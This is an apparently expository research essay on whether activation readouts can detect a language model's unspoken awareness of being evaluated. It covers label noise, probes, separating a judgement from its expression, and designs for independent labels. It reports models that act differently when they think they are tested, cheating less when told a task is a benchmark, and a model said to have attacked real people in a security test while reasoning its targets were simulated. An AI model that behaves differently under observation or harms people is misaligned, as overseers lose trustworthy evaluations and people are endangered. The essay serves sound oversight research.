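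However, the first column supports the worry. When the system prompt doesn't mention evaluation, the model marks nearly every exam question and few harmful requests, though both come from benchmarks. On prompts where the original Qwen had called the question test-like, the trained model used the marker 72.4% of the time, against 16.5% on the others. On prompts where the original had suspected the user of testing it, the rate was 10.6%, against 23.7% on the others. The second training step probably encouraged this, because it rewarded the marker on benchmark questions regardless of what the model had noticed about them. Without a statement in the system prompt, the marker may indicate only that the model recognises a question as exam material, and not that it recognises it is being tested.

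The mismatch between the marker and awareness of being tested doesn't explain the poor scores by itself. If it were the main reason, probes for test-like questions should have done better than the rest. Two of the ten probes come from remarks of this kind, and their medians were 0.642 and 0.477.

The marker is also a form of behaviour, as Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge. A model can recognise a test and still leave the marker out. In the simulated office work, the model left it out almost every time, even when the system prompt said it was being evaluated. With the same statement, it left the marker out of 12% to 38% of answers on the four test sets used to score the readouts. Some apparent false alarms could therefore be cases where the readout correctly detected recognition but the marker didn't appear.

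Chance may add further errors in the labels. Donnelly and colleagues labelled each prompt from a single answer, because the overall marker rates hardly changed when they sampled the same prompts eight times. However, the overall rate can stay stable even if different prompts get the marker each time. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate was 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between samples. The expected standard deviation would be 2.3 points if every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of a marker, and zero if each prompt always gave the same result. Many of the labels on this test set may therefore be close to random, which limits the score that any readout of the prompt could achieve. The labels on BBH are much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points where pure chance would give 3.4. If the model sometimes recognises a test only while reasoning,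 readouts from the middle of its reasoning should do better, but on EvalAwareBench the probes scored only 0.37 to 0.65 at that stage.

### Readouts from before the training

Another worry is that Donnelly and colleagues built the readouts on the original Qwen, and the training that followed may have changed how the model represents tests. A steering experiment partly eases this worry for the 16-pair direction. Adding the direction raised the marker rate from 5.0% to 40.8% on HarmBench and from 14.8% to 37.5% on WildChat. Subtracting it lowered the rate on TruthfulQA, another set of exam-like questions, from 99.9% to 79.1%. The direction therefore still affected the marker after training. This is another case where steering worked but detection mostly failed, since the direction's readings hardly predicted the marker on three of the four test sets.

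The steering result doesn't show whether the other readouts can be trusted, and some of them have a more specific weakness. Six probes come from moments when the original model was about to say that it was being tested, so they may detect preparation to say so. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words a model is disposed to say. Donnelly and colleagues trained their model not to say that it was being tested. A readout that depends on upcoming words could fail on a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, even if the readout works well on models that talk about tests.

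Fitting new probes to the trained model would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train the probes on some test sets, using the marker as the label, and score them on others. If the new probes worked, the model had the information and the original readouts missed it, although the probes might only detect that a section sign is coming. If they failed too, the labels are probably too noisy, or the model doesn't store the information along a direction that carries over from one test set to another.

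Donnelly and colleagues describe their test as easy, because the model relies on conspicuous cues and gives a visible signal. The study covers one model and one training recipe. Its results are a good reason not to assume that an existing readout detects unspoken awareness, but they are weaker evidence that the activations don't contain it.

### Separating a judgement from its expression

If a readout reflects both what a model has concluded and what it is about to say, researchers could try to remove the influence of what it is about to say. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for simpler judgements, such as whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. They call the model's internal assessment its "judgement" and its stated answer its "verdict". A model that judges an answer correct should say "Yes" to "Is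 the proposed answer correct?" and "No" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

They first computed a difference of means, w, between activations for correct and incorrect answers under the ordinary question. To find the part of w that depends on expression, they

1. gave the model the same input with two different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other;
2. repeated this for many inputs and pairs of instructions, and subtracted the average difference for each pair;
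3. found the few directions along which the remaining differences vary most, typically eight;
4. removed the component of w that lies in the space spanned by these directions.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing the judgement and the second the next word. Under the ordinary question, a correct answer gives (2, 3) and a wrong one (−2, −3), so their difference is w = (4, 6). Under the negated question, the judgement stays the same but the word changes, which gives (2, −3) and (−2, 3). The readings along w are 8 − 18 = −10 for the correct answer and 10 for the wrong one, so the readout gets both backwards. The activations for the two questions differ by (0, 6) and (0, −6), so only the second number changes. Removing it from w leaves (4, 0), which gives 8 for the correct answer and −8 for the wrong one under either question.

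The subspace is "label-free" because finding these directions doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, whereas finding the original w does. Jang and colleagues tested the method on four models and four sets of questions, with instructions that they hadn't used to find the directions. The table gives AUROC scores against the true answers.

| Instruction | Original readout | Readout after removal | Readout fitted to this instruction | Model's verdict |
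|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

The corrected readout recovers information that the model's verdicts get wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether answers to MMLU questions were incorrect, its verdicts scored 0.351, which is worse than guessing, while the corrected readout scored 0.767. Jang and colleagues also fitted the readout to the model's verdicts on the ordinary question instead of to the true answers. They then applied it under the negated question, to inputs where the model's two verdicts contradicted each other. The corrected readout predicted the ordinary verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953.

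This is strong evidence that the information behind the ordinary verdict survives a change of instruction. It is less clear whether all of that information should be called "judgement". A readout fitted before the model had seen the judgement question scored 0.741, compared with 0.812 just after it. Some of the signal may therefore reflect how easy a question is, or how confident the model was when it wrote the answer.

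Jang and colleagues describe their result as a separation within the activations, "not a mechanistic decomposition" of what the model does. They removed the expression directions from the readout but didn't change the model, so the experiment shows what researchers can read, not how the model turns a judgement into a word. Steering along the original w made verdicts of "correct" more likely, while steering along random directions had almost no effect. This supports the claim that w controls the verdict, but doesn't show that its two parts have separate roles. Testing that would require changing each part alone. If their roles are separate, changing only the expression part should switch the word from "Yes" to "No" without affecting other answers that depend on the same judgement.

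The method doesn't carry over directly to unspoken awareness, because Jang and colleagues always asked the model for a verdict, and asking about a test may create the recognition that researchers want to detect. Their results may still help researchers choose which layer to read. Halfway through the network, the uncorrected readout scored about 0.78 under the ordinary question, the negated question and the instruction in which "No" means correct. At 90% of the depth, it scored 0.813 under the ordinary question but only 0.632 to 0.648 under the other two. Donnelly and colleagues' best probe read layer 51 of 64, chosen because it best predicted what the original model said about tests. A probe at an earlier layer might depend less on the words the model is about to produce.

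### What an independent label would need to be

Jang and colleagues had an answer key, so they could show that their readout was right and the verdict wrong. Nobody has a key for evaluation awareness, and the model's own remarks can't serve as one. Suppose a model recognises 40 of 100 tests as tests but says so in only 10. A perfect readout flags all 40, but 30 of these count as false alarms if the remarks are the label. A bad readout that flags the 10 tests the model remarked on and 30 it did not recognise gets the same score. A third readout that flags only those 10 gets a perfect score but adds no information beyond the remarks.

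Labels based on the source of a prompt avoid this problem but describe the prompt instead of the model. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes separate real evaluation prompts from real deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The activations therefore contain information about the difference, but a model may still treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. These scores also change with the wording of the prompts that define the probe.

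What a model says about its situation isn't a safe label either. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a UK AISI security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If its reasoning and its answers disagree, at least one of them is a bad label for what guided the attack.

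Changes in behaviour are another possible source of evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% and 53%). The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but it shows how information about a test can affect a model whether or not the model mentions it. Because the result is a difference between rates over many runs, it doesn't provide a label for any single run. It also measures the effect of telling a model about a test, not whether the model would have noticed one.

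A readout can correct conclusions drawn from behaviour only if the label describes the model's state in a particular run and is right in some runs where the behaviour is misleading. The label also can't come from the readout or share its errors. Researchers can get close to this by controlling what a model can recognise. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model organism that treated any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Researchers could train two copies of a model, teaching one that company X only runs tests and company Y is an ordinary customer, and teaching the other the reverse. Both copies would then receive the same prompts, half mentioning X and half mentioning Y.

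In each copy, a good readout should be higher for the company the copy knows to be a tester. Features of the text couldn't explain this pattern, because it has to reverse between the copies. If the prompts contain no other hints, the runs with the ordinary customer are also reliable examples of a model that hasn't recognised a test. The runs with the tester are less certain, since a model may know that the company is a tester but fail to apply that knowledge. To check them, researchers could take the tester runs in which the model never mentions a test and see whether it cheats less when the reading is high.

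Cheating less is also behaviour, so this label isn't independent of everything the model does. It only needs to be independent of the remarks that the readout is supposed to correct. If recognising a test never changed a model's conduct, an experiment like this could not confirm the recognition, but the recognition wouldn't make the test results misleading either.
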